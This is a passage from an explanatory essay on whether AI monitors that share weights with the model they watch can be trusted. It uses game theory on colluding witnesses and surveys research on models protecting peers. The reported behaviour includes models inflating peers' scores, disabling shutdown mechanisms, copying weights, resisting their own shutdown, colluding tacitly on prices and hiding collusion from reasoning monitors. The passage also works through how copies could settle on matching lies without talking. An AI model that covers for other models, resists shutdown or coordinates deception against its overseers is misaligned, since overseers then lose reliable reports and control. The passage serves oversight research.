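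Exactly opposed witnesses cannot both gain from a joint lie. Suppose the right level of access is 0.5, the subject wants 0.6 and the monitor wants 0.4. Any move from 0.5 towards one witness's ideal is a move away from the other's. Taking turns would not help them either. If they arranged for a grant of 0.6 half of the time and 0.4 the other half, each one's average loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.02, because a miss of 0.2 counts four times as much as a miss of 0.1. So when opposed biases are small enough for full revelation, the fully revealing equilibrium is also strong. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, likewise finds no profitable joint lie for two opposed witnesses in a model where lying reduces a witness's payoff.

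### What full disclosure requires of a colluding committee

Zapechelnyuk (2013), in *Eliciting information from a committee*, states the common pattern in these examples as a theorem. If informed experts collude in what they disclose, then "under fairly general conditions" a decision-maker can obtain full disclosure if and only if the outcome is Pareto undominated for the experts (no other outcome would be better for all of them).

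Zapechelnyuk treats this as a mechanism design problem. The decision-maker commits in advance to a response for every combination of reports, which the developer in a cheap-talk game cannot do. Zapechelnyuk also uses axiomatic bargaining, which describes an agreement by the properties it should have instead of modelling the negotiation step by step. One typical property is that no other agreement would make all the parties better off. The experts can therefore reach agreements that witnesses who only talk beforehand might fail to keep.

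To see why the "only if" half holds, suppose a rule did obtain full disclosure. Then in each state, some combination of reports would lead to the developer's best action for that state. The witnesses can send any report in any state, with no direct penalty for lying, so they could send the same combination in a different state. If the right level of access were 0.5 and all of them preferred 0.6, they could send the reports they would have sent if the right level were 0.6. A binding promise doesn't help, because any rule that responds correctly to an honest 0.6 responds the same way to a false one.

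The "if" half depends on the theorem's general conditions, which must exclude the case where the subject always wants deployment and the monitor never does. In that case, no outcome is better for both than the right decision, yet the developer learns nothing from them because any bargain between them would be the same in both states.

For quadratic losses, one can infer a geometric version of the "only if" condition. Suppose the witnesses shift the action away from the right one by a small step v. A witness with bias b was at a distance |b| from its ideal and is now at a distance |b − v|. Expanding the squares gives

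|b − v|² < |b|² exactly when 2 b·v > |v|²,

where b·v is the sum of the products of the matching components. If the step is short enough, the right-hand condition holds whenever b·v is positive, that is, whenever the step points within 90 degrees of the witness's bias. A joint lie that benefits everyone therefore exists if some direction lies within 90 degrees of every bias. To rule it out, the biases must surround zero, in the sense that some weighted average of them, with no negative weights, equals zero. (This applies when the developer's options are finely graded and the right action is not at the edge of the range. With a few widely spaced options, even a lie in a direction that everyone likes may overshoot.)

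On a single scale, biases surround zero if at least one witness wants more than is right and another wants less. With two questions and two witnesses, the biases surround zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) allowed a trade. A third witness with a bias of (−1, −1) would rule out that trade, since the three biases sum to zero and any step that benefits the first two harms the third. An unbiased witness is also enough on its own, because any departure from the right action makes it worse off.

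All of this concerns lies that the whole committee has to join. If the developer's rule let a majority decide, the first two witnesses could lie together without the third. This is a general problem with majority rule. To prevent pairs from colluding, every two of the three witnesses would have to be exactly opposed, which is impossible because two witnesses exactly opposed to a third want the same thing.

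If the witnesses' biases are almost exactly opposed, a joint lie causes only a small error. Suppose the biases are (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), so the witnesses disagree about computing power but both want slightly too much network access. They can gain by jointly overstating the right amount of network access by 0.2. This moves the outcome from 1.02 to 1 away from each witness's ideal, and it leaves the developer with an error of 0.2, much smaller than either witness's bias. The developer is exposed mainly to the part of the bias that the witnesses share.

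Competition among witnesses also helps the receiver in models without cheap talk. *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar, 2023) studies senders who commit to disclosure policies before they learn the state. It shows that, with normally distributed states and quadratic losses, the receiver does better when the senders compete than when they cooperate. Commitment removes the temptation to lie after seeing the state, so collusion in this model hurts the receiver through what the senders jointly choose to reveal.

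### Partial answers that withstand collusion

A developer that cannot get full revelation may still get a useful partial answer. Lu studies monotonic equilibria, in which each witness's messages have an order, such as 0, 1, 2, and a witness never sends a lower message in a higher state. The developer raises its action whenever one witness's message goes up and no other goes down. Lu justifies this by noting that the developer might misunderstand a message. If it hears an unexpected combination, it may suspect that it has misread one message as a neighbouring one, and so choose an action between those that fit the likely readings.

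The requirement excludes the main constructions for a single scale. Under the lower-report rule, raising one of two equal reports has no effect. A lone increase also has no effect under majority rule, and the punishing actions for opposed witnesses can reduce access when a report goes up.

In exchange, many of the remaining equilibria are safe from joint lies. Suppose the subject wants 0.1 more access than is right and the monitor wants 0.1 less. In the best monotonic equilibrium, each witness sends 0 or 1, and the developer adds the two numbers.

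| Right level of access | Subject sends | Monitor sends | Sum | Access granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

The cut-offs follow from the same indifference condition as with one witness. At 0.2 the subject wants 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, and at 0.8 the monitor wants 0.7, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9. In the middle range, the subject might want a higher grant and the monitor a lower one, but the subject is already sending its highest message and the monitor its lowest. Lu proves that this pattern is general. If the witnesses can be ranked by bias, every monotonic equilibrium has a version with the same results in which any witness that would gain from a higher action has no higher message to send, and any witness that would gain from a lower action has no lower one. No group of such witnesses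 can then gain by changing messages together.

The developer's average loss in this example is about 0.019, compared with 0.031 when it questions only one AI. Full revelation would bring the loss to zero, and with these biases it also withstands joint lies. But it works only if the developer is prepared to punish disagreements, whereas the rule of adding up messages requires no such threat.

The developer does worse when the witnesses are biased in the same direction. In the standard case of evenly distributed states and quadratic losses, the best monotonic equilibrium is the same as the best equilibrium with the least biased witness alone. If the subject's bias is 0.1 and the monitor's is 0.3, the developer learns no more than it would from the subject alone. Lu takes this result from an earlier paper, *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu, 2017), which requires equilibria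 to hold under a broad class of beliefs about errors in what the witnesses observe, and also concludes that small and opposite biases are best for the developer.

The 2018 paper is an unfinished draft. It only sketches the proof that, when witnesses are biased in opposite directions, the developer needs just the least biased one on each side. It also compares only monotonic equilibria, so a non-monotonic collusion-proof equilibrium might do better when the witnesses have different biases.

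Lu's guarantee also excludes witnesses with identical biases, which matters for copies. The ranking requires that whenever one witness is indifferent between two actions, a witness ranked as more biased strictly prefers the higher one. Witnesses with biases of 0.10 and 0.11 meet this condition, but two witnesses with a bias of 0.10 do not, because they are indifferent at the same point.

### Why identical witnesses amount to one

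If two witnesses have identical preferences, both know the state, and can coordinate their reports perfectly, the developer learns no more from them than from a single witness that has the same preferences and knowledge and sends both reports. Whatever rule the developer uses to turn pairs of reports into actions, the two witnesses agree in each state on which available action is best, and they send a pair of reports that produces it. The single witness faces the same available actions and can make the same choices. The developer then hears the same pairs in the same states and draws the same conclusions.

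Every equilibrium with two such witnesses that withstands joint lies therefore has the same outcome as some equilibrium with one. The reverse also holds, because the developer can always ignore the second witness. With a bias of 0.1, only the one-witness partition remains, with its cut-off at 0.3 and an average loss of 0.031. The same proof works for a thousand witnesses, so their coordinated denials in the deployment decision are as worthless as one witness's denial was.

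Unlike the pair that exchanged favours, identical witnesses do not need to trust each other to lie together. Once their joint lie secures the action they both like best among those available, neither can gain by deviating from the lie. So if any joint lie is profitable for them, the best one is self-enforcing, and Aumann's test and the weaker test of Bernheim and colleagues give the same result.

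The proof also doesn't depend on how the developer arrived at its rule. A developer that can make binding promises still effectively faces one witness, although it can do better than in cheap talk. If a single witness would tell the truth because even the smallest available lie would overshoot what it wants, identical witnesses have no profitable joint lie either.

Identical preferences don't prevent experts from reporting truthfully when they cannot lie jointly. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) constructs an equilibrium in which two experts with the same preferences choose an experiment and then report its result honestly to a decision-maker. The experts do as well in this equilibrium as a sender who could commit in advance to a way of disclosing information.

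In the running example, the best experiment for witnesses that want deployment would be a test that a harmless subject always passes and a scheming one passes just under 21% of the time. A pass would bring the probability of scheming just below 5%, and the developer would deploy in about 84% of cases. But after a failed test, both witnesses would prefer to report a pass. If they can do so together and the developer knows it, a reported pass carries no information and the developer never deploys. A known ability to lie jointly therefore leaves these witnesses worse off too.

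Stopping the witnesses from talking to each other does not always help. *Should straw polls be banned?* (Ali and Bohren, 2019) considers a committee whose members each have partial information and agree with one another but not with the person who appointed them. That person must use a threshold rule, such as approving a proposal if at least three members vote for it. If the committee plays the equilibrium it likes best, she gains nothing by banning discussion before the vote. The paper also gives examples in which a ban does help. In some, she can choose which equilibrium the committee plays. In others, she can use a rule that gives members different weights, or one under which an extra vote in favour can count against the proposal.

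## Whether copies of a model want the same thing

Two witnesses with identical preferences are no more useful to the developer than one. The monitor runs on the same weights as the subject, but the two may still have different preferences, because weights only determine how a model responds to its input, and these two instances receive different inputs. The subject's prompt is to do a job, and the monitor's is to report on the subject. Whether they prefer the same decision depends on the kind of goal that shapes their reports.

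### Four kinds of goal

Suppose the subject has a hidden goal about the world, such as the bankruptcy of a particular company. The goal is met no matter which copy causes the bankruptcy. If deploying the subject would help, a monitor with the same goal has as much reason to favor deployment as the subject does.

Two copies with the same weights have different aims if each copy's goal is its own survival or its own score, because "own" refers to a different instance in each case. The copies become rivals if, for example, the developer will keep only one of them.

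A copy's goal may also come from its assigned role, in which case a copy told to monitor will actually do so. If the copy it monitors is scheming, that copy's hidden goal came from its own prompt or task, so the monitor does not share that goal.

Finally, neither copy may have a hidden goal. Both then want the developer to make the right decision.

The table shows what each copy gains from the developer's decision, with the subject's payoff first and the monitor's second.

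| Goal that shapes the reports | Deploy a scheming subject | Hold back a scheming subject | Deploy a harmless subject | Hold back a harmless subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the world | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| About oneself, with room for only one copy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Set by the assigned role | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the model's hidden goal is about the world, both copies get the same payoff in every column. Their biases are identical, so their denials are worthless as evidence. If there is no hidden goal, the subject is harmless and both copies want it deployed, as in the last two columns of the first row, but the developer still hears the same two denials.

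Rivals have exactly opposed interests, so the monitor would accuse a harmless subject as readily as it would expose a scheming one. As shown earlier, cheap talk from such witnesses about a yes-or-no question conveys no information, and the developer therefore never deploys.

A monitor that takes its goal from its role wants the right decision in both states. It is an unbiased witness, so the developer can follow its report and ignore the subject's. If it makes no mistakes, its denial alone lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to zero.

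Copies with goals about themselves aren't always rivals, however. A developer that catches the subject scheming might retire the weights they share, so a monitor that wants to stay in use would have a reason to hide the scheming. If the monitor's session ends after its report whatever the developer decides, it may have no stake in the decision.

The developer does not know which of these cases it faces, but it can calculate how much risk of collusion is acceptable. Suppose the subject always denies scheming and the monitor always clears a harmless subject. Then two denials justify deployment only if the chance that the monitor would cover for a scheming subject is below about 21%, by the same arithmetic as for a lone subject that might confess.

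### Models that protect other models

The most direct evidence on whether models cover for each other comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), a study by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They tested eight models: two from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5). In each scenario, the model works for a fictional company on a task involving another AI system, its "peer", such as grading the peer's answers or tidying up a server that holds the peer's weights. If the model does the task faithfully, the company will shut the peer down or delete its weights.

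The model reads about its past interactions with the peer but gets no instruction to protect it. In the main version of the experiment, this history is a summary of 47 rounds of trust games, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight models sometimes protected the peer, by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving differently when they believed nobody was watching, or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so even for uncooperative peers, but more often for cooperative ones.

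For a developer that relies on a monitor's report, the inflated scores matter most. The researchers measured how often a model raised a failing peer's score above the shutdown threshold. To remove the effect of ordinary leniency and marking errors, they subtracted how often it did so when the company's documents did not mention shutdown. If a model inflated 60% of the scores when the documents mentioned shutdown and 15% when they did not, they would record a rate of 45%.

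The journalist Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical. Unlike an inflated score, an open refusal alerts the developer to a problem.

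An outside replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed that models favour peers in their evaluations, and favour them more when they have a better record, but it did not confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their setup unchanged.

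More reasoning before acting also affected peer preservation, increasing it in Gemini 3 Flash and reducing it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5.2. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more peer preservation.

### Prompts and role-play

A model told that it has a trusted partner, then given a task that would destroy that partner, might protect the partner because that is how such stories usually go. According to Kahn, Potter and colleagues list this kind of role-play among the possible explanations, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm acquired in safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve peers. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know which is right.

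Similar doubts apply to experiments in which models resist shutdown. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which this behaviour almost disappeared once the prompts no longer stressed the importance of achieving a goal. A LessWrong post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, describes simple scenarios in which models always complied with shutdown when their instructions contained no conflicting goals. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown and where in the prompt that instruction appeared.

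Song replied that the peer-preservation prompts contained nothing stressing the importance of the task. But they did include instructions to make a coherent plan and carry on without asking permission, which might encourage the model to act on its own initiative. The same group's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, includes a version without these instructions. Other versions replace the trust games with a record of small talk about weather and travel, name the model's real developer instead of a fictional company, or instruct the model not to inflate grades or move files. Another replaces the peer's weights with a customer database, to test whether models merely try to save anything that looks valuable.

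A monitor that covers for the subject because the situation resembles a story about loyalty may only be role-playing, but it still gives the developer a false report. If role-play is the cause, the developer may be able to get a faithful report by giving the monitor only the subject's work, with no history of friendship.

### Favouring a peer without sharing its goal

By default, the follow-up study gives the model and its peer the same family name, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", so the results could reflect loyalty between copies. The replication tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much the models protected humans and AI peers.

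This counts against a shared long-term goal as the explanation, because a model that schemes with its copies has no obvious reason to save a human colleague's job. The effect of past cooperation also counts against it, because a copy could serve a goal about the world equally well whether or not it had been generous in a trust game. The evidence is not conclusive, since a model might treat a peer's bad record as a sign that the peer had different goals. But a general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both findings more simply.

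For the developer's immediate decision, a monitor that wants to spare the subject is biased in the subject's favour whatever its reason, but the reason affects how strong the bias is and which cases it covers. The peers in these experiments had made losses, answered questions badly or left old files on a server, and nobody had accused them of scheming. A monitor that inflates a weak peer's grade out of something like kindness might still report a dangerous one, whereas a monitor that shared the subject's hidden goal would have most reason to lie when the subject was dangerous.

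The distinction also affects the choice of monitor. If models protect anyone they have worked with, choosing a monitor with different weights may not remove the bias, but hiding the relationship might. A follow-up experiment addresses part of this question by varying whether the peer is described as coming from the same model family, another family or an invented one. It cannot establish that two copies share a goal beyond the peer's survival.

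Concern for a peer can also make a model resist its own shutdown more. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had a peer, and in 1% when it had none. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its peer would "lose its partner". So even goals that look self-centred may give copies a shared interest instead of making them rivals.

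The replication also mentions a real incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had built an unsanctioned message board and took unauthorised actions to help their peers. However, these agents could talk to each other, and agents can help each other with a task without sharing any goal beyond it.

### Rival copies in a market

Rivalry between copies may not protect the developer, even when each copy has a separate stake. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) put two copies of a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in charge of competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, both firms set a price for a product that cost $1 to make. Under full competition, each would charge about $1.47. If they set prices together to maximise their combined profit, each would charge about $1.93.

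At the monopoly price, each firm earns $33.75 per round, compared with $22.30 under competition. But neither can trust the other to keep its price high. The paper's demand formula implies that if only one firm cut its price to $1.66, it would earn about $41 and its rival about $20. The copies therefore face the same kind of dilemma as the two witnesses who could exchange favours across two questions.

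The experimenters told each copy to maximise its own firm's profit and did not mention collusion. Prices began near the competitive level but averaged $1.67 over the 300 rounds, and profits rose 44% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The paper cites earlier studies in which models based on GPT-4 also colluded tacitly on prices, and others in which models divided up markets.

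Part of the price rise may reflect poor decisions by a small model. When the experimenters told the copies to avoid collusion, the average price went up to $1.90 while the gain in profit fell to 19% of the possible range. When they presented the same problem as abstract mathematics, the model charged $2.83, far more than even a monopolist should. High prices in this experiment are therefore not always a sign of cooperation. The instruction to avoid collusion worked better with a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

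Critics also object that laboratory markets leave out uncertain demand, differing costs and regulators. The paper argues that real markets have other features, such as stable groups of competitors, that make collusion easier. For AI witnesses, the more important difference is repetition. A firm that undercuts its rival can expect a response in later rounds, but a monitor questioned only once has no later rounds. The experiment also cannot show whether identical weights matter, because the model played only against itself. Copies that report once and cannot see each other's past choices would have to coordinate in some other way, which the next section discusses.

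If copies do collude, their written reasoning may not reveal it. The experimenters adjusted the model's internal activity while it reasoned, which raised its profits from near the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. Another AI that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. Seven AI judges from different model families did no better at tracking the change.

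### Copies as judges of each other's work

Some experiments find that copies report on each other faithfully. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software problems and then rate the fixes. In one condition, the model rated its own fix in a new conversation, where the fix appeared as material supplied by the user. A monitor reading a copy's work is in a similar position. In this condition, a randomly chosen successful fix had a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one about 99% of the time.

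The ratings became less reliable when the model judged its work in the same conversation that produced it. The figure fell to 92% when the model gave its rating in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote the fix and the rating in a single response. The models mostly became too generous towards failed fixes. In one test, they became five times as likely to approve code with security flaws. More reasoning did not consistently help.

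Models were lenient when the layout of the conversation presented the work as their own. Just telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in all ten models they tested, though not in every setting. They recommend moving the work into a new context before asking for a judgment. The monitor in the running example already has its own context, so it should largely avoid this problem.

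The study also shows that a model can judge its own work leniently without any hidden goal. Khullar and colleagues point out that ruling out scheming therefore does not rule out failures that look like collusion, and that such failures are not decisive evidence of scheming. A developer that catches the monitor overlooking the subject's faults would need more evidence to conclude that the two share a goal.

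Research on whether AI judges prefer their own answers to those of other models is similarly mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but that much of this preference was justified because those answers were better. Unjustified preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

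Another part of the measured self-preference is guesswork. Judges tend to be unsure about the hard questions they get wrong, and an unsure judge will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this in reproductions of four influential studies. Uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and after the correction, 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own work.

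Some self-preference seems to depend on a model recognizing its own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess which outputs were their own and found a stronger bias where they guessed correctly, especially on programming tasks. Labels that state who wrote an output may also matter. Khullar and colleagues found that they had little effect for code, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias judges in either direction.

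These measurements are encouraging about monitors that have no hidden goal or take their goal from their role, but they cover ordinary errors, which a scheming model would have little reason to hide. A monitor that shared the subject's goal could grade thousands of software fixes accurately and lie only when asked whether the subject was scheming. The chance that a monitor would cover for the subject has to be below 21%, and the developer cannot use the monitor's error rate on such tests as an estimate of that chance.

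## How copies can settle on the same false story without talking

Even when two copies want the same decision, their false answers have to match if the developer questions them separately. Suppose the subject is scheming and changed a configuration file overnight to serve its hidden goal. The developer asks the subject and the monitor why the file changed, in separate conversations. Both know the reason and want to hide it. But if the subject says it was a routine update and the monitor says it was a bug fix, the developer knows that at least one of them is wrong.

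Honest witnesses who know the reason easily give matching accounts, because there is only one truth to report. To match, witnesses who lie must each guess which of many possible stories the other will tell.

### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considered a man who loses his wife in a department store. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go wherever she expects him to go. They will probably meet if some place is so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It may stand out because of precedent, symmetry or a conspicuous sign, even if other places would work just as well.

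Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he admitted was an unscientific sample. When people had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from this group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for people tossing coins. When they had to meet a stranger in New York with no place or time arranged, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Even when they could write any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

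A focal point usually has to be unique as well as prominent. In one puzzle, parachutists had to find each other using a map with one house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

People also matched when they preferred different matches. In one version of heads or tails, two heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and two tails paid the reverse. Most people in both roles chose heads, and a randomly paired A and B would have matched about 58% of the time. In a game for three players named A, B and C, all three had to write the letters in the same order, and the player whose letter came first earned the most. Most players wrote ABC, including 14 of the 16 Cs, who earned the least from it. A randomly chosen A, B and C would all have written ABC about 55% of the time. If they had picked among the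 six orders at random, they would have matched less than 3% of the time.

*Focal Points and Payoff Information* cites a series of later experiments in which people coordinated very effectively using labels alone, as long as every possible match paid all the players the same. Copies that share a goal about the world are roughly in that position, because it makes no difference to them which innocent explanation the developer believes.

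### The chance that false stories match

Suppose there are ten plausible innocent explanations for the change to the file, and each witness independently picks explanation k with probability p_k. The chance that n witnesses all pick explanation k is p_k multiplied by itself n times. Adding these chances over the ten explanations gives the chance that all the stories match:

P(match) = p₁ⁿ + p₂ⁿ + … + p₁₀ⁿ

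If two witnesses choose evenly among the ten, they match 10% of the time. If each picks the same favorite 80% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, they match about 64% of the time, almost always on the favorite.

| Number of witnesses | No favorite | Favorite chosen 50% of the time | Favorite chosen 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 64% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 51% |
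| 4 | 0.1% | 6% | 41% |

Whether a lie is worth the risk depends on the stakes. Count the result of telling the truth as 0. Let G be what a witness gains if the false stories match and the developer believes them, and let L be what it loses if they conflict. If q is the chance of a match, lying pays on average when

qG − (1 − q)L > 0, that is, when q > L/(G + L).

If G equals L, the chance of a match has to exceed 50% for lying to be worthwhile. If each witness picks the favorite 80% of the time, two or three witnesses would lie, but four would not. If each witness picked it 95% of the time, the developer would need fourteen witnesses to bring the chance of a match below 50%.

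The outcome is just as sensitive to the stakes. If the witnesses would lose three times as much from conflicting stories as they would gain from a successful lie, lying is worthwhile only when the chance of a match exceeds 75%, and even two witnesses would tell the truth. But L counts only what the witnesses lose beyond what they would lose by confessing. If the developer responds to a conflict as it would to a confession, by not deploying the subject, L is zero, and a scheming witness loses nothing by trying a false story, however unlikely a match is.

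The calculation so far assumes that the other witness lies too. If the monitor might confess, the subject has to multiply the chance of a match by the chance that the monitor lies. With two witnesses, an 80% favorite and equal stakes, the subject would lie only if it thought the monitor was more than about 78% likely to lie too.

The formula also assumes that the witnesses can't communicate, but this assumption can fail even when agents are meant to be isolated. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that built the message board mentioned earlier, yet about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

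### Why a denial is easier than a story

If the developer asks only whether the subject is scheming, there is just one false answer. Every witness that lies says no, so p for that answer is 1, and so is any power of p. However many witnesses lie, their answers will match, even in separate conversations. Questioning witnesses separately therefore doesn't make a flat denial riskier.

An open question is harder for liars because several false answers are plausible and none may stand out. If n witnesses choose independently among m equally attractive stories, they all pick the same one with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. Follow-up questions can lower the chance of a match further. If the witnesses had a 64% chance of matching on each of three unrelated details, they would match on all three about 26% of the time. But the details of a story are rarely unrelated. Once both witnesses have said "routine update",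 the obvious answer to the next question may be the same for both.

A large number of possible stories does not help the developer if one of them clearly stands out. The monitor in the running example has read the subject's work, which may already contain an explanation of the change. If it does, the monitor doesn't need to guess which story the subject will tell. Both witnesses might also claim not to know why the file changed, which requires as little coordination as a denial.

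The wording of the question can create a focal point too. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people argued over how to divide $16, with one offering the other $2 and the other demanding half. A mediator then suggested to both that they split it $11 and $5, and each had to write down a claim separately. All 15 people who answered followed the suggestion, although nothing obliged them to. A developer that asks "Was this a routine update?" may likewise give both witnesses the same story.

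Adding detail to a question can replace one focal point with another instead of leaving people without one. Schelling asked pairs to share a $25 tax without talking, and told them that one earned $100 and the other $150. Most settled on shares of $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally instead.

### Three ways for copies to match

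Copies might match through salience, as Schelling's respondents did. Each witness would give the excuse it expects the other to find most obvious. This could also work between different models, since models trained on much the same text may share an idea of which excuse is most natural.

Copies might also match without considering each other. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the developer removed the randomness and asked two copies the same question in the same context, they would give the same answer, barring small numerical differences. If the randomness stays, the probabilities in the matching formula are the model's own, so when one answer is much more likely than the others, both copies will often give it.

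This second route depends on similar inputs, but the subject and the monitor have different prompts. Suppose the subject picks "routine update" 80% of the time, but the monitor, because of its different context, picks it only 30% of the time. If each chooses evenly among the other nine stories the rest of the time, the chance of a match drops from 64% to about 26%.

Finally, a copy might reason that the other copy will decide as it does. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the idea that an agent can predict its counterpart's move by examining its own reasoning, if it knows that the counterpart reasons in exactly the same way.

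Asking about two quantities at once protected the developer because, although the witnesses could gain by overstating together, neither could rely on the other to do so. Superrational reasoning would threaten that protection. A superrational copy would expect the other copy to choose as it does, so it would ignore the cases in which only one of them lies. It would then lie, because each witness loses 1 if both tell the truth and only 0.5 if both lie.

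The usual objection is that the subject's choice has no effect on the monitor's, so the truth still pays better. A superrational copy would reply that its choice is evidence of the monitor's choice even though it doesn't cause it. How strong must that evidence be? Let r be the probability that the monitor makes the same choice as the subject, whichever choice that is. Lying alone costs the subject 1.25, and telling the truth while the monitor lies costs it 0.25. Its expected loss is lower from lying when

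0.5r + 1.25(1 − r) < 1r + 0.25(1 − r),

which holds when r is greater than two-thirds. Different prompts might push r below that level, since a copy asked to do a job and a copy asked to report on it are not facing the same decision.

Superrationality mainly helps witnesses decide whether to lie. It could, for example, remove the subject's doubt about whether the monitor will confess. But if ten stories are equally good, knowing that they reason identically is not enough for the copies to settle on the same one. They also need something in the situation that leads both to it.

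### How well models match people, and each other

Two recent studies measured how often models make matching choices without communicating. The models weren't asked to lie in either study, so the results don't measure their willingness to deceive.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 questions, which might list five years or five prizes to choose from. The models answered under three instructions. In "pick" they could choose any option, in "guess" they had to predict a partner's choice, and in "coordinate" both partners were paid only if their choices matched. The researchers told the models that their partner was another language model. Each model answered every question 90 times,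 with the options in three random orders.

The researchers calculated the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, using the formula above for two witnesses, and multiplied it by the number of options. Random choice would therefore give a score of 1, and the maximum on a question with five options is 5. The table gives average scores for people and for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama (three versions with 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (two versions with 72 billion).

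| Instruction | Amsterdam: people | Llama | Qwen | Nottingham: people | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People hardly matched unless they were trying to. In Nottingham, their score rose from 1.20 to 2.18 when they were rewarded for matching. The Llama models scored 2.21 with no reason to match and only 2.50 when they tried, so most of the models' agreement seems to come from similar computation rather than from thinking about a partner. On a question with five options, a score of 2.50 means matching half of the time, which is the rate at which a lie breaks even when G equals L.

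The main comparison pooled seven models from three families, including two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. This mixed group did about as well as people in Amsterdam, but Aharon and colleagues report that people in Nottingham clearly beat it when the task was to guess or coordinate. Models matched better within a family than across families. The researchers say the Nottingham participants still led on those two tasks, although the paper's averages put the Llama family ahead on both. Models in a family are related versions, and exact copies would presumably match more often if they had the same prompt.

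The models failed on some questions that people found easy. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help them coordinate when the order varies. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly below the 2.80 they scored when they weren't asked to coordinate.

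A hint about what to look for changed the results a great deal. When the prompt recommended the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only place on the list outside the United States. They scored 4.96 under "pick", close to the maximum, but only 2.86 under "coordinate". A prompt to think about local culture raised the Llama family's coordination score in Nottingham to 2.66 and Qwen's to 2.31. Two witnesses given the same hint may therefore match much more often than two given different hints.

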